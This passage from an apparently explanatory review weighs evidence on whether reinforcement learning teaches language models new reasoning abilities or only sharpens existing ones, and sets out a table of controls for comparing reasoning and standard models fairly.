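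Training on the worked solutions is a small amount of distillation, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone adds ability. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One starting model, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from R1, got only 15% of MATH500 right with one attempt, while Qwen3-8B scored 93% with thinking on in Wang and colleagues' tests. A token limit or a strict answer format may have caused correct reasoning to be marked wrong, and some of the gain may come from the models learning to finish their answers.

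In November 2026, Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argued that the question has no single answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do:

| Can the base model carry out the separate steps? | Does it sometimes produce a full solution? | Likely effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Makes existing solutions more reliable |
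| Yes | Rarely or never | Can teach the combination, but only if some attempts succeed |
| No | No | Little, until other training supplies the missing steps |

Some of the three small models in Qu's experiments could carry out every step reliably but didn't improve with training, because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough to make the training effective. This may explain why Yuan and colleagues and *Select and Improve* got different results. Perhaps Yuan and colleagues' model found some complete solutions by chance, while the one in *Select and Improve* needed examples first.

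Qu also cites 2026 experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which the effect of reinforcement learning depended on the order of training stages. Applying it directly to models partway through their first stage of training improved results with both one attempt and many. When the models had first imitated written solutions, reinforcement learning mostly narrowed the range of their answers.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Good evidence shows that ordinary reinforcement learning on standard mathematics problems mostly improves the use of existing abilities, and good evidence from artificial tasks shows that reinforcement learning can teach new combinations of abilities. But nearly all of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions of their best models, so outside researchers can't tell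 whether much longer training of such large models has a different effect.

### Does the ability remain when the trace is gone?

A model might be able to use a skill without writing the steps if training has put that skill into its weights, and Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* that this happens. They used reinforcement learning to train several models on one kind of task at a time: GSM8K word problems, commonsense questions, or multiple-choice questions about code in Rust, OCaml and PHP.

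The traces grew longer as accuracy rose, then became shorter while accuracy stayed about the same. When the researchers turned reasoning off after training, the models performed just as well. Singh and colleagues compare this to a person who first has to concentrate on a skill and later performs it automatically. They think the trace helped the models learn but was not needed afterward.

That would be direct evidence of built-in ability, but the study doesn't establish it. The paper doesn't report the accuracy or answer lengths of the models with reasoning turned off, so readers can't rule out thinking leakage. The tasks were also short enough for a model to answer many of the questions in one pass, which the depth argument rules out for long enough serial tasks.

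The skill also seems to have been narrow. Accuracy on benchmarks outside the training data started to fall when the traces began to shrink, and kept falling as training continued. So a model can become less dependent on its trace for one task while getting worse at others.

### What a fair comparison needs

Each control in this table removes one alternative explanation for a gap between two accuracy curves:

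| Control | What the evaluator does | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Runs one hybrid model with thinking on and off | The models differ in size, data or training |
| Equal tokens | Gives both sides the same total number of tokens | The better model only did more computation |
| Room to answer | Sets the limit well above the longest correct response | The model ran out of tokens |
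| Solvable items | Checks every item with an exact solver | The task was impossible |
| Unseen items | Creates new items after the models were trained | The model remembered the answers |
| Step-level scoring | Checks every step and records corrections | Small errors added up and looked like a sudden loss of ability |
| Tools stated | Lists the tools and gives both sides the same ones | A program did the work |

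The first control is suitable for studying traces but not training. To study what training adds, researchers need two models that started from the same weights, as in the comparisons with base models. Even in a hybrid model, the setting without thinking isn't a clean baseline, because Zhu and colleagues, among others, found that thinking leaks into it.

If both models get enough tokens for the reasoning model to answer, the standard model will have some left over. The evaluator can use these for extra attempts, as Apple's researchers did. On the 100-step task, B needs 20,000 tokens for one attempt, which is enough for ten attempts by A. With a program to pick out a correct answer, A would succeed about 99% of the time, compared with 61% for B. Without one, A's accuracy would still be 37%. It is therefore better to report accuracy at several budgets, with one attempt and with many.

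Some of the River Crossing puzzles in Apple's study had no solution, which shows why the item checks matter. It is harder to ensure that a model hasn't seen the test items for ordinary mathematics than for puzzles. Zhang and colleagues removed the AIME 2022 and 2023 problems from their training data, but the base model may already have seen them in its first stage of training.

Step-level scoring is the only control in the table that would fully explain the difference between A and B. It would show that A makes mistakes on 1% of its steps, while B makes mistakes on 2% but corrects most of them. But it requires access to the steps, and commercial models usually hide their traces. Evaluators can avoid this problem by designing tasks that make the model report its current state in the answer, as in the running-sum test.

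The results of Du and colleagues suggest another control, grading every answer both strictly and leniently. If only the strict score rises, the model has learned to present answers it could already find.
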